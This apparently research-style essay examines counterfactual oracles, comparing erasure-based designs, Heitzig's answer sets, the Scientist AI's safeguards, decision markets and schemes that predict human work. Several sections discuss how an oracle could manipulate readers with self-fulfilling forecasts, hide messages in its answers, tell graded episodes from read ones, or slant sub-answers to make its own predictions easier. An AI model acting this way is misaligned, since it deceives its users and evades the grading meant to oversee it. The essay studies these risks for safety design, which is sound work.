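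Suppose the designers counted the startup's failure as the harm, though Bengio and colleagues have far larger harms in mind. With no answer, the odds of failure are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Announcing a 0.1 chance of success raises them to 9, six times as high, so a strict enough limit would block that answer. A rule that prefers less harm would choose to announce 0.9. The system would be steering the founder's future, but by a rule that people wrote and can inspect. Heitzig offers his smallest set as a replacement that does not steer towards any outcome, though he notes that the Scaffold releases one output and his method produces a set. The founder might reasonably prefer steering by a rule she can inspect to a neutral range that cuts her chances of success to 0.18.

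The case for the Predictor's safety is partly statistical. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even with the Scaffold's checks, would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set limit. They prove that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The paper argues that R is tiny because the harms it considers require many coordinated mistakes. In one example, the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies and causes the harm only if it wrongly approves 100 of them for each of 100 users. If one network in 100 makes any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a network's errors are unlikely to be independent,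 and the paper concedes that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice.

The theorem also offers little assurance against the manipulation that erasure was designed to stop, because its argument doesn't cover harms that need only one error. In the share-price example, a single forecast was enough to ruin the company. To guard against such a forecast, the Scientist AI relies on the Scaffold's rules and on training that never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers.

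Another example in the paper shows a limit of that protection. A marker moves one step left or right each turn, and any chance the forecaster announces between 25% and 75% becomes the true chance. A forecaster could steer the marker to a target by always announcing a high chance of a step towards it. A Predictor that treats mirror-image futures alike, as the Bayesian posterior does here, cannot steer towards a spot on the right, because it would have to steer equally towards the matching spot on the left. It could still steer towards the centre, which is its own mirror image.

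### What the earlier papers recommended

Heitzig attributes the advice to ask only counterfactual questions to two earlier papers from the same research programme, but neither gives it in the form he criticises. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives upper limits on the chance that an action causes harm, using the most cautious of the theories that fit the data well. It does not discuss asking what would happen if an answer were deleted.

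*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) recommends counterfactual questions and cites Armstrong's work on oracles. But it would ask the system how probable an event would be if the system were to output q, for several values of q. These questions are about the world in which people read the answer, and the replies trace out the curve g that Heitzig's method needs. The paper describes ensuring that the replies are accurate as an open problem. If several answers are consistent, it suggests choosing among them without regard to consequences, for example by taking the one that commits least about the future, which is similar in spirit to Heitzig's smallest set.

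The advice Heitzig describes seems to come from another paper by the group, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which considers questions that assume the output has no influence. Either way, his objection applies to Armstrong's oracle.

### What each approach has to assume

The table applies the approaches to the startup, using Heitzig's reaction curve and his baseline of 0.4.

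| Approach | Answer | What decides between several answers | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 0.4 | The question has only one answer | A draw the oracle cannot predict or affect, a secure grader, and no interest in later episodes |
| One self-consistent number | 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 | The oracle | Accurate estimates of readers' reactions, and trust in the oracle's choice |
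| Heitzig's interval | 0.1 to 0.4 | A rule based only on which sets contain which | Accurate estimates of reactions, and reactions that meet his two conditions |
| Scientist AI | 0.9, if the rule prefers a lower chance of failure | An audited rule in the Scaffold | Accurate estimates of reactions, and training that never favours a Predictor for its effects |

The last three approaches all require knowing how people would react to answers that the oracle never gives. Each question gets only one announcement, so if the oracle announces 0.1 and the startup fails, nobody finds out what would have happened after an announcement of 0.9. Heitzig lists this among his open questions. Testing other answers would mean announcing numbers that aren't the oracle's real predictions, and a founder who heard 0.9 by chance might borrow money because of it. An erasure is a much less risky experiment, because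 Alice only loses one answer, and the outcome directly tests the answer that the oracle gave.

To learn from announcements, Heitzig would train a network to estimate people's reactions, score it only on accuracy, and leave the choice of answer to a separate search. No learning signal may pass back through that choice, because the network could then raise its score by misreporting those reactions so that the search picks whichever outcome is easiest to predict. A counterfactual oracle doesn't need this barrier because it gets no reward for answers that people read.

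For some questions, Alice loses nothing by asking about the world in which the answer goes unread. If nobody's reaction can change the outcome, Heitzig's set contains a single number, the one a counterfactual oracle would give. The founder may also want to know where her company is heading before she decides whether to show investors a forecast. From the figure of 0.4 she learns what would happen if she showed them nothing, which she could not work out from a self-consistent answer of 0.1.

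Warnings are the clearest case. Holtman points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them prevent what is predicted. The medical score that settled at 30% was self-consistent, whereas the counterfactual answer of 50% would have led to the patient getting the stronger treatment, which would have made the answer wrong.

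## What can forecasts of a world that never heard them be used for?

A warning works by changing what happens, so people deciding whether to act on one need to know what will happen if they do nothing. A counterfactual oracle's answer comes close to that. Suppose a river town asks how likely it is to flood next week, and the oracle answers 20%. A flood would cost the town $50 million. Temporary barriers cost $1.5 million to put up and would stop nine floods in ten. Acting is worthwhile when

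p · L · r > c

Here p is the chance of a flood if nobody reads the answer, L is the loss a flood would cause, r is the share of that loss that acting would prevent, and c is the cost of acting. The town should put up the barriers because p · L · r is $9 million, which is more than c. The same holds whenever p is above 3.3%.

A forecast that allowed for its own effect could not guide this decision, because the town's response would make any announced probability wrong. If the town hears a figure above 3.3%, it puts up the barriers and the chance of a flood falls to 2%. If it hears a lower figure, such as 2%, it leaves them in storage and the chance goes back to 20%.

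Several entries in Armstrong's *Contest* use the oracle for warnings. Wei Dai's "Pre-crime" asks it to predict crimes so that people can prevent them, and the grader checks its predictions against a crime database. Another of Wei Dai's entries asks for future newspaper articles, which would report any disaster in time for readers to prepare. A third entry submits every question on the forecasting site Metaculus that resolves before a given date, and rewards the oracle with the points it would have earned there. The Metaculus entry would be the easiest to run because the site already resolves its questions. A crime database contains only recorded crimes, so "Pre-crime" would train the oracle to predict police records, and its warnings might send officers back to the districts they already watch.

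### What the town has to find out for itself

The oracle supplies only p, so someone else has to estimate r, the share of floods the barriers would stop. If the barriers leak and stop only one flood in ten, the town should use them only when p is above 30%. A town that didn't know about the leaks would waste money by using them after an accurate forecast of 20%. The clinic that withdrew radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours made a similar mistake. It had accurate survival forecasts but misjudged which patients the treatment helped.

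The town also has to know what p already includes. After an erasure, it still has its ordinary weather service and might put up the barriers on that advice. If it would do so half the time, the chance of a flood when nobody reads the oracle's answer is 11%, midway between 20% without barriers and 2% with them. A council that mistook 11% for the risk without barriers would value them at about $5 million instead of $9 million.

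The town can avoid this problem by asking how high the river will rise upstream. Barriers in the town don't change that level, so the forecast applies whether or not the town acts, and anyone can check it afterwards. For this reason, one contestant restricted a question to earthquakes, volcanoes and asteroid impacts, and gave it to a low-bandwidth oracle, whose answers people always read. Erasure is needed for harms that people can prevent at the source, such as crimes, epidemics and bank runs.

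### Telling a good warning from a false alarm

Suppose the oracle gives 200 flood warnings a year to towns along the river, each with a forecast of 20%. The towns always put up their barriers, and about four of the warnings are followed by a flood. The true risk without barriers could be 20%, with barriers that stop nine floods in ten, or it could be 4%, with barriers that stop half. In the first case the barriers save the towns a lot of money, and in the second they cost more than they save. The records can't distinguish the two cases, because they show only p · (1 − r), where p is the true risk without barriers and r is the share of floods the barriers stop, and this is 2% either way.

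The medical risk scores described earlier have the same problem. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that treatment records would solve it, because it is hard to tell how much the score influenced a doctor's decision.

Software companies face a version of this problem. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a firm that uses automated tests to decide which changes to its AI products to release. The firm used to try every change on real users but now tries only a few, so it no longer sees the results of decisions based on the tests. If changes that score well stop helping customers, the remaining trials may not show it. The paper proposes running the full trial on a random fraction of the changes that would otherwise have gone straight to release.

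Erased warnings do the same for the oracle. When warnings are erased, they can't prompt towns to build barriers, so the flood rate is p itself. But the evidence accumulates slowly. At ε = 1%, two of the 200 warnings are erased each year. If the true risk is 20%, there is a 64% chance that neither town floods, so one year's erasures are little help in distinguishing a good oracle from an alarmist one. Estimating a 20% risk to within about five percentage points takes 64 erased warnings, or 32 years at this rate.

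### The warning that nobody reads

Each unread warning costs a town $7.5 million on average, which is the $9 million it would have saved minus the price of the barriers. Two unread warnings a year cost $15 million, which is small compared with the roughly $1.5 billion that the 198 read warnings save, but two towns bear the whole loss. In general, erasing a share ε of the warnings gives up the same share of their benefit.

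Some harms are too serious to leave anyone without a score. In such settings, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues treat the damage from withholding a score as infinite and conclude that users must settle for a less accurate one. They find holdout sets easier to justify for tooth decay or minor infections, where ordinary care usually catches the problem anyway.

Users will also be tempted to read erased answers, which are still stored in the machine. A mayor watching the river rise has a strong reason to have someone open the file. Occasional reading would do limited damage to the oracle's incentives. In the earlier share-price example, the forecast that ruins the company would become the oracle's best answer only if people read the answer after more than 91% of erasures. But for the gravest questions, they might read it almost every time.

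The grader could cancel the reward whenever somebody opens the file, which would remove the oracle's motive to influence readers but would also bias its forecasts. Suppose storms follow half of the questions, and the chance of a flood is 35% with a storm and 5% without, for an average of 20%. If officials open four in five of the erased answers when a storm comes and none when it doesn't, most of the answers left to grade come from cases without a storm. The oracle would then maximize its expected reward by forecasting a 10% chance of a flood, half the true risk.

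Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also mention giving the held-out patients a score based only on expert opinion, without telling staff which patients these are. The towns could likewise receive an ordinary forecast in place of the erased one, without knowing which they had. Nobody would then know that there was a hidden answer to look for. The oracle would be predicting a world in which people heard the substitute, which might suit the towns well, since they would rely on the substitute if they had no oracle. The towns would have to agree to this in advance.

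### Disasters that disable the grader

An oracle trained on graded answers underestimates any disaster that would destroy its grader, as when it estimated a 15% flood risk at 10.5% in the earlier example. Wei Dai noted this limit in the "Pre-crime" entry, because the worst crimes an oracle might warn of include attacks on the oracle itself.

In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai suggested a partial way around this. If an attack might fail, the oracle will still predict failed attacks, and people can treat such a prediction as a warning. But the predicted probability understates the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack, and 90% of attacks would disable the grader. The oracle will then predict about a 1.1% chance of a failed attack, and people can work back to the 10% only if they know how often attacks succeed.

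A commenter proposed a cleverer test. The users ask the oracle to predict how heavily they will guard the grader, and after an erasure they make that decision at random. Suppose they toss a fair coin to choose between a light guard and a heavy one. If no attack could disable the grader, the oracle's best answer is 50% for each. But if an attack would disable the grader 20% of the time under a light guard and never under a heavy one, the grader survives more often under the heavy one. The heavy guard is then in place in 56% of the cases where the grader can still score the answer, so the oracle gives it a probability of 56%. An answer above 50% for the heavy guard therefore reveals the danger of an attack.

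The signal is weak for small risks. If the danger under a light guard is 1%, the answer is 50.3%, and no forecaster is accurate enough for a difference of 0.3 points to mean much. The test also needs an oracle that works out in advance which outcomes its grader will survive to record.

### Prices, and questions asked again

Armstrong's sample question was what Google's share price would be in a month if nobody saw the answer. He suggested that this would show the company's true value and could help remove noise from the stock market. The claim about true value seems too strong, because the oracle would predict what traders will pay, including the effect of any mania among them.

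The forecast's value to a trader depends on how much money is traded on it. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, compares two forecasters in a simple market model. One reports a useful signal about the next price change in full, and the other cautiously reports a quarter of it. When nobody trades on the forecasts, their mean squared errors are 0.25 and 0.81. Trading on a forecast pushes the price against it, and under Schmitt's formulas heavy trading can reverse the ranking, raising the error to 2.07 for the full signal and lowering it to 0.42 for the cautious one.

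Alice could not learn this from erased episodes. Schmitt proves that records from a market where nobody acted on the forecast fit every possible strength of reaction equally well. To learn how far her own trades move the price, she would have to vary their size at random in the episodes where she reads the answer. A small investor can skip this step, because Schmitt also shows that the gap shrinks as the trades get smaller.

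Another contestant tried to keep the two worlds alike for as long as possible by delaying the answer. The oracle chooses a time, and the users automatically receive an alert then unless an erasure blocks it. If an erasure does block it, they do not find out until the episode ends, when they enter the time they wish the alert had come. The grader penalises the oracle by the squared difference between the two times. Until the alert arrives, nobody has learned anything from the oracle, so events run as they would in an erased episode. The contestant suggested using the alert to stop a research programme before its results become worthless or dangerous, and to tell investors when their own trades have made a series of price forecasts too inaccurate to use.

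Squared error is a poor choice for the grader here. If trouble is equally likely in month 2 and month 10, the oracle's best answer is month 6, which is four months too late half the time. Penalizing late alerts more heavily than early ones would work better.

In Wei Dai's "Debate prep", users repeatedly ask the oracle how a coming debate will go, and the candidate prepares a reply to each prediction. They stop when the candidate consistently wins the predicted debate or an erasure occurs. Each forecast accounts for the preparation already done and omits only its own effect. When a forecast no longer leads the candidate to change plans, it describes the debate that will actually happen. With ten rounds at ε = 1%, there is about a 10% chance that an erasure ends the process early, leaving the candidate to debate with the current plan.

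The town could use the same method to find r. It first asks for the chance of a flood and is told 20%. It then commits to putting up the barriers and asks again. If the oracle answers 2%, the barriers avert nine-tenths of the loss. The town's commitment only has to cover the case where the second answer is erased, because the oracle is graded only in that case. If the town gets to read the answer, it can still decide not to put the barriers up.

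### Choosing between options

A commitment of this kind lets users get advice from an oracle that only makes forecasts. In the *Contest*, Armstrong imagines having a million AI safety projects to choose from. The users commit that if they don't see the oracle's answer, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. They then ask the oracle which team would beat the others most consistently.

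Alice can get more information by asking for a forecast of every option. Suppose she has K options and the oracle gives a forecast oₖ for each. After an erasure, a lottery picks one option, Alice carries it out, and the grader scores only the forecast for that option. The expected reward is

E(R) = ε · Σₖ (1/K) · E(S(F, oₖ) | E, k)

where F is the result and k after the bar means that the lottery picked option k. Each forecast appears in only one term of the sum, so the oracle does best by making every one of them honest. When Alice reads the forecasts, she simply takes the option with the best one.

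Erasures provide few trials. Suppose she advises 5,000 schools, each choosing among the same 20 tutoring programmes. At ε = 2% there are 100 erasures, or about five trials per programme. If results vary between schools with a standard deviation of 10 points, five trials estimate a programme's average effect with a standard error of about 4.5 points. An oracle that has prior information about schools and tutoring can do better, but five trials do little to correct it if it is wrong about one programme.

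The lottery has to include the bad programmes too, so if one of the 20 does harm, about five schools will get it. If Alice quietly left it out, the oracle would never be graded on that forecast and could call the programme the best of the 20 without being penalised.

Computer scientists have proved that this drawback is hard to avoid. In a decision market, experts forecast the result of each option before a decision maker chooses one. Nobody can score the forecasts for the options not taken. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* how this rewards lying. In their example, a company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, but an expert believes the solar figure should be 1/3. The market scores experts on how much they improve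 the previous forecast. If the expert tells the truth, the company chooses wind, the correction to solar goes unscored, and the expert gets no points. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the expert expects to gain 2/9 of a point for the correction.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, prove that scoring can make honesty the uniquely best policy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. They divide each score by the probability of choosing that option. An option chosen one time in 1,000 has its score multiplied by 1,000, so on average the expert gains as much from honesty about that option as about any other. But the smaller the chance, the larger the payment the company may have to make. They also concede that a manager's promise to sometimes hire the worse candidate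 is not credible.

Alice's scheme meets their condition. Each programme has at least a 0.1% chance of being picked at any school (2% divided by 20), and she doesn't need the weights because her lottery has equal odds. She would need them if a machine read the hidden forecasts and gave promising programmes better odds, so that fewer schools got a bad one. Without the weights, the oracle could gain by steering the lottery towards programmes whose results are easy to predict.

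A decision market has one large advantage over Alice's scheme, because it also scores the forecast for the option that the decision maker picks on the experts' advice, while Alice discards the results from the 98% of schools where people read the forecasts. Discarding them does protect her against effects that the market's theory leaves out. Chen and colleagues assume that forecasts influence the result only through the choice of option, but a forecast that people read might also discourage the tutors or persuade Alice of something unrelated.

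*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) avoids random trials by having two predictors compete. Suppose one option succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%. A single predictor scored by squared error has an expected penalty of 0.25 on the first and 0.1875 on the second, so it benefits from making the better option look worse. Hudson instead rewards each predictor with its own score minus its rival's. Steering the choice towards the more predictable option then raises both scores equally, so neither predictor benefits. Hudson proves that under this rule the decision maker can always take the best option. The proof assumes that both predictors know the true odds and, as in a decision market, that forecasts affect outcomes only by influencing the choice. The method would suit Alice if she worried about biased advice but not about answers that manipulate her in other ways.

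### Does it matter why an option was chosen?

The oracle forecasts how a programme performs when a lottery picks it, but the programme may perform differently when Alice picks it on the oracle's advice. Teachers may work harder on a programme because a famous oracle recommended it, or make less effort because they rely on the programme. If thousands of schools adopt the same programme at once, there may not be enough good tutors, which could not happen when only five schools were trying it.

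One of Armstrong's toy simulations is an extreme case. He trained a low-bandwidth oracle to name the most profitable of several companies. Being named by the oracle raised profit by 10 for half of the companies and lowered it by 10 for the other half. Company B earns an average of 22 if it isn't named and 12 if it is, while company I earns 15 if it isn't named and 25 if it is. Random trials would rank B above I, and anyone who published that advice would have chosen the wrong company.

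Alice can reduce the difference by telling each school only which programme it will get, and not whether the oracle or the lottery chose it. A contestant who wanted an oracle to rank a million experiments used similar secrecy, because the contestant feared that researchers would otherwise treat the oracle's favourite differently. A computer program picked three of the experiments at random and hid the oracle's ranking until people had run all three and a panel had judged the results.

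Keeping the forecasts secret does not correct errors in them. Suppose all 20 programmes are equally good, and the oracle bases its forecasts on only five trials of each. The forecasts will differ by chance, and the highest of the 20 will be about 8 points too high on average. Alice will choose that programme and be disappointed, even if no teacher ever learns why she chose it.

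## Can it save people work by predicting what they would have produced?

The difference between a world where the oracle's answer is read and one where it isn't is not a drawback when Alice wants a piece of work rather than a forecast. Suppose her town needs a report on a proposed dam. She commits to having a committee spend a year writing the report if the oracle's answer is erased, and she asks the oracle to predict the text. Usually the answer isn't erased, so she reads the predicted report straight away and the committee never meets. She learns what its members would have written had they not seen the oracle's version, which is what she wanted to know.

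Armstrong thought saving people work was the best use anyone had found for a counterfactual oracle. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, he praises entries that ask for "what humans would have achieved had they done the work". He gave the $350 prize for counterfactual oracles to Wei Dai, who had submitted several entries that could each have won it.

One of them asks for the best posts that will appear during some future period on the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss AI safety. After an erasure, the grader waits for the period to end and picks the highest-voted posts. A machine-learning model then measures how similar the oracle's posts are to the winning posts. This needs no special commitment, because the forum's members would be writing anyway. Wei Dai expected it to speed up safety research considerably, and thought it safe because researchers would see only posts like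 those they would have written themselves.

In another of Wei Dai's entries, a machine asks the oracle what a committee would recommend doing next, then does it. The committee may recommend asking the oracle something else, such as what would happen after a certain action. Once the machine has several such forecasts, it asks what the committee would recommend given them. The committee only has to meet after an erasure, so it could direct the machine all day while seldom meeting.

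Christiano had described nearly the same arrangement in *human in the counterfactual loop*, where a machine acts on a prediction of what its human overseer would say. The overseer could be a group, or even a democracy, because the people consulted can take as long as they like.

A contestant called cousin_it proposed having the oracle predict a message from your future self, so you don't have to know in advance what information you will want. If you get no answer from the oracle, you wait a week and then write the most useful message you can to your past self. It could contain scientific papers, the location of a disaster or lottery numbers.

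### What the commitment costs

If Alice asks 100 questions like the one about the dam, with ε at 1%, the committee will on average spend a year writing one report, and the oracle will predict the other 99. Averaged over all 100 reports, that is about four days of committee work per report.

However, the amount of real work she has to do depends on chance. If she asks all 100 questions in the same year, there is a 37% chance that she has to do no work and an 8% chance that she has to do three or more years of it. One contestant wanted to know what they would think about a problem after studying it for ten years. For the oracle's prediction to be gradable, they would have to be willing to spend those ten years.

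The oracle predicts what people actually do after an erasure, so a promise to do the work is not much use if they would break it. If the committee would lose interest halfway through the report in three cases out of ten, the accurate prediction is a 30% chance of half a report.

Saving people this work also leaves the grader few reports to score. Christiano thought a sophisticated predictor could manage with very few direct observations of its overseer. Someone who has heard a person say "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the person would object to a plan to drop them. But he argued against reducing the consultations to zero, because a weak predictor needs the data and people consulted once a century may forget what they are supposed to be doing.

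Past work can supply many more examples, as resolved questions do for forecasts. *PreScience* (2026) gives a model the earlier papers that most influenced a real paper and has it predict that paper's title and abstract. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) is closer to Wei Dai's entry, because a model reads the papers on a topic up to a cutoff date and forecasts ideas. A forecast counts as realised if a later paper matches it under a fixed rubric. The benchmark limits the number of forecasts, and it doesn't measure the quality of the ideas. A broad forecast may also resemble several later papers, so an oracle graded this way could do well by being vague, which would be a problem for Alice too.

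Alice can also chain predictions. She shows the researchers the predicted posts for next year, then asks what they would write the year after. Ten rounds would usually pass without an erasure, giving her ten years of predicted research within days. But errors build up. If each round preserves 90% of the value of the real work, only 35% is left after ten. Alice would not learn this directly from an erasure in the tenth round, because it tests only whether the oracle can predict what people write after reading the predictions from the first nine.

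### No better than the people it predicts

One commenter in the *Contest* imagined asking an oracle for an essay on the importance of coffee. If the oracle's essay is erased, an expert writes the best essay they can, and the grader compares the two. The commenter added that this "only gives you human levels of performance". The oracle may know more about coffee than the expert, but it loses marks for including anything the expert would have left out.

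This limit now matters a lot in mathematics. Suppose that in 2025 Alice had asked an oracle what ten leading specialists would write about Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, after a year of work. An accurate prediction would almost certainly have been a report of partial progress, even if the oracle could have found the proof itself. An AI system found a proof in 2026. The limit matters less in forecasting. AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters, so Alice would gain little by asking what a panel of forecasters would say instead of asking for the forecast directly.

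In both fields, though, a machine can score the result itself, with a proof checker or a record of what happened, so Alice doesn't need to ask about people. She needs predictions of human work for questions like the dam, where the answer depends on how the town weighs cheap electricity against a drowned valley, and no later measurement will show who was right. The limit matters less in such cases, since nobody has a better standard to train an oracle on. It may still do some harm, because a machine's answer might include a consideration that the whole committee would have missed, and this method would train the machine to leave it out.

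She can raise the limit by committing to more work, for example with a larger committee or over five years instead of one. She can also let the committee use AI tools after an erasure. In *Against mimicry*, on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, Christiano similarly suggests having the machine imitate a person with an AI assistant for tasks that people do badly. If the committee uses AI, the predicted report would include whatever the AI contributed, and a hostile system could have written part of it.

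A predicted decision can also be better than a real one when time is short. An operator who has two seconds to stop a machine will make mistakes that they would not make after an hour's thought, and the oracle can predict what they would decide after that hour. Christiano proposed testing this on recorded decisions by checking whether an AI or a human better predicts the outcome of long deliberation. If the AI does, he argued, the case for having a person make the quick decision becomes much weaker.

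### Grading a text

All of this depends on a grader that can compare two documents. The obvious method is to measure the distance d between the oracle's answer o and the text t that people write. The best answer is then the one with the lowest expected distance,

Σ P(t | E) · d(o, t)

where the sum runs over all the texts that people might write after an erasure. Software for translating languages uses the same principle under the name of minimum Bayes risk decoding. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) describes its ideal version as choosing the text with the highest expected similarity to what humans would write.

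Suppose the committee would write one of two reports about the dam, recommending building it with probability 0.6 and recommending against it with probability 0.4. Each report has ten sentences, none of which appear in the other. The grader counts the sentences in which the oracle's answer differs from the real report and squares the count.

| The oracle's answer | Penalty if the committee says build | Penalty if it says don't build | Expected penalty |
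|---|---|---|---|
| The "build" report | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Six sentences from "build", four from "don't build" | 16 | 36 | 24 |
| The "don't build" report | 100 | 0 | 60 |

The best answer is a mixture that contradicts itself and that no committee would sign. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) reports that the optimum "may settle between modes". In its data, the text chosen using common similarity measures was the optimal one for a cluster of similar outcomes in fewer than half of the cases.

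Leaving out the squaring would help in this example. The best answer would be the "build" report, though Alice would not learn that there was a 40% chance of the opposite advice. With more documents, even a plain count can fail. Suppose the committee can afford two of three projects and is equally likely to choose any pair. An answer that names one of the pairs is wrong about 1.33 projects on average, because it differs from each of the other pairs on two projects. The answer "fund all three" is always wrong about one project, so it gets the best score even though it exceeds the budget.

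### Scoring a distribution and drawing from it

Alternatively, the oracle can give a probability to every possible text. After an erasure, the grader gives the oracle a score of log q(t), where q(t) is the probability the oracle gave to the text t that people wrote. In a read episode, a random device draws one text according to the oracle's probabilities, and Alice reads it.

In the dam example, let q be the probability that the oracle gives to the "build" report. Its expected score is 0.6 · ln q + 0.4 · ln(1 − q). The score is highest at the true value of q = 0.6, where it is −0.67, compared with −0.69 at 0.5 and −0.98 at 0.9. Alice gets the "build" report six times in ten and the other report the rest of the time. Either way, she reads a document that the committee might have written. If she has the device draw ten reports, she can also see roughly how divided the committee would be.

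Nobody could write down a probability for every text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 words. The logarithmic score needs only the probability of the text that was actually produced, and *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains that no other proper scoring rule has this property, apart from trivial variants of the logarithmic score. The Brier score for a whole text would also need the probabilities of all the others. A language model gives a probability to each next word given the words before it, and the product of these is the probability of the text, so the grader only has to add up 1,000 logarithms. Developers already train language models this way. Shao and colleagues also show that the Brier score becomes usable, and stays proper, if the grader applies it to one word at a time.

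The logarithm has no lower limit, which is a problem when grades are scarce. A single report to which the oracle gave almost no probability can outweigh all the other grades Alice collects in years.

The score also depends mostly on wording. Suppose a good oracle loses about one point per word on a 1,500-word report because people can phrase things in many ways. If it gives a "build" recommendation a 50% chance when the true chance is 60%, it loses only 0.02 more points on average. Arbital's *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* offers a remedy based on the fact that the sum of two proper scoring rules is also proper. Alice can add a separate score for the recommendation and multiply it by 1,000, so that the oracle loses about 20 points for the same mistake.

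Drawing from a distribution also makes it harder for the oracle to hide a message in its answer. Under a distance measure, the oracle picks the exact text that Alice reads, so it can hide a message in its choice, as it can with proofs. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes avoiding this problem as the main advantage of scoring probabilities. To give a text with a message a 1% chance of being drawn, the oracle has to take that 1% away from texts that people would write, which lowers its expected score by about 0.01. Even this small loss is enough to deter an oracle that cares only about its score.

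However, the method may give the oracle a clue about whether it is being graded. The grader runs a stored copy of the oracle on words people wrote, whereas in a read episode the oracle continues from words the random device drew. A capable oracle might notice the difference, and the design relies on it being unable to tell whether it is being graded. The two cases look more alike as the oracle's probabilities become more accurate.

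### When the oracle cannot do the work itself

A drawn text states guesses as facts. Suppose cousin_it's message to a past self would include the winning lottery numbers. The oracle can predict that the message will contain six numbers but not which ones, so it spreads its probability over all the combinations. The drawn message will still state, for example, that the winning numbers were 4, 11, 19, 23, 38 and 41, but a ticket with those numbers will be no more likely to win than any other. Predicted research has the same fault, because a predicted paper about an experiment will contain results that nobody measured. Alice can guard against this by drawing ten messages and comparing them. If all ten name the same town as the site of a flood, the oracle gives that town a high probability, whereas ten different sets of lottery numbers show that it is guessing.

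Drawing many texts doesn't help with work the oracle can't do. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines training a robot to stack blocks by imitating a person who succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. If it is judged by how often it matches the person, its best strategy is to knock the blocks over every time, because that matches 5% of the time and stacking them slowly never does.

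An oracle asked for a mathematician's work could be in the same position. Say the mathematician would find a proof 95% of the time, and the oracle can't find it but can write a convincing account of failure. Under a grader that rewards only exact matches, the oracle should write the account of failure. Under the logarithmic score, the result is worse for the reader, because the oracle gives 95% of its probability to texts that look like a finished proof. Since it doesn't know the real proof, nearly every such text drawn will contain an error. A proof checker would catch the error, but nothing would catch the equivalent in a report about a dam, where the oracle might only imitate an argument that the committee would have worked out carefully.

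Wei Dai lists a more serious form of this worry in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. An oracle that cannot predict people exactly might predict something that resembles a person but has different values. Cohen and Hutter (2025) are more hopeful. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they examine six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each one is mistaken. Their conclusion concerns only extinction, so even if they are right, Alice would still have to check the reasoning in her report.

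### Letting people consult the oracle after an erasure

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, entered a proposal that would raise the human limit much further. It adapts iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's plan for training an AI to imitate a person who has copies of that AI to help. After an erasure, a person answers the question and may ask the oracle anything except the question itself. Hubinger writes the oracle's loss, which it tries to keep small, as

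L = d(H(Q | M), M(Q))

M(Q) is the oracle's hidden answer to the question Q, and H(Q | M) is the answer a person gives when they can consult the oracle M. The person's sub-questions follow the same rules, so the oracle's answer to each one may also be erased, and somebody then has to answer that sub-question.

Suppose a person can combine ten sub-answers in a day. The oracle's answer to the main question then predicts one day of work based on ten sub-answers, each of which predicts another day of work based on ten more. With three levels of sub-answers, the total is 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 days of work. With six levels, it is over a million days, or about 3,000 years. Yet when an answer is erased, one person typically has to do only one day of work.

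Wei Dai warned that the oracle might choose sub-answers that make the main answer easier to predict, because the person reads them before writing the text that the grader will use. In the dam example, an honest summary of the evidence leaves a 60% chance that the person says "build", and the best expected score is −0.67. A slanted summary that makes everyone say "don't build" would raise that score to zero. This is another self-confirming prediction, but it happens in the erased episodes, which are supposed to be free of them.

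Christiano replied that the oracle answers each question to do well on that question alone, so it gains nothing by slanting one sub-answer to help with another. An oracle that cared about its other rewards would be dangerous even without nesting, because it could use its first answer to get itself an easier second question. Wei Dai found this reasonable but suspected that nesting was still worse. If each oracle wants to do well on some fixed set of questions, manipulating people between separate questions changes only which questions come up, whereas manipulating them within a nest makes the same question easier to answer.

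Another commenter raised a problem that Christiano's reply does not seem to solve. The oracle could answer every question with an argument so persuasive that whoever reads it writes down the same argument as their own answer. If all the sub-answers consist of this argument, the person will repeat it, so the argument is also the accurate prediction for the main question. Each answer is the best one for its own question, given the others, so this can happen even if each copy of the oracle optimizes only its own answer. Only questions that people answer without help would break the pattern, and those questions affect the top answers less the deeper they are in the nest.

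Hubinger's first response was to reward the oracle only when all the sub-questions were erased as well, so that no person had read anything it wrote. If each erasure were drawn separately with probability ε = 1%, a question with ten sub-questions would be graded about once in 10²² attempts. Hubinger suggested raising the chance of erasure with each sub-question, or giving much larger rewards for erasures deeper down.

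A single draw for the whole nest of questions would make complete erasures common enough. But Wei Dai pointed out that people would then have to answer every question themselves, and the number of questions grows exponentially with depth. Three levels would take 1,111 days of work, and six would take 3,000 years. People would run out of time and money long before finishing, and since the oracle predicts what would really happen, it would predict the unfinished result. It would be simpler to have some people think normally for a while and write down their thoughts, as in the entry about forum posts, and Wei Dai no longer saw what the nesting added.

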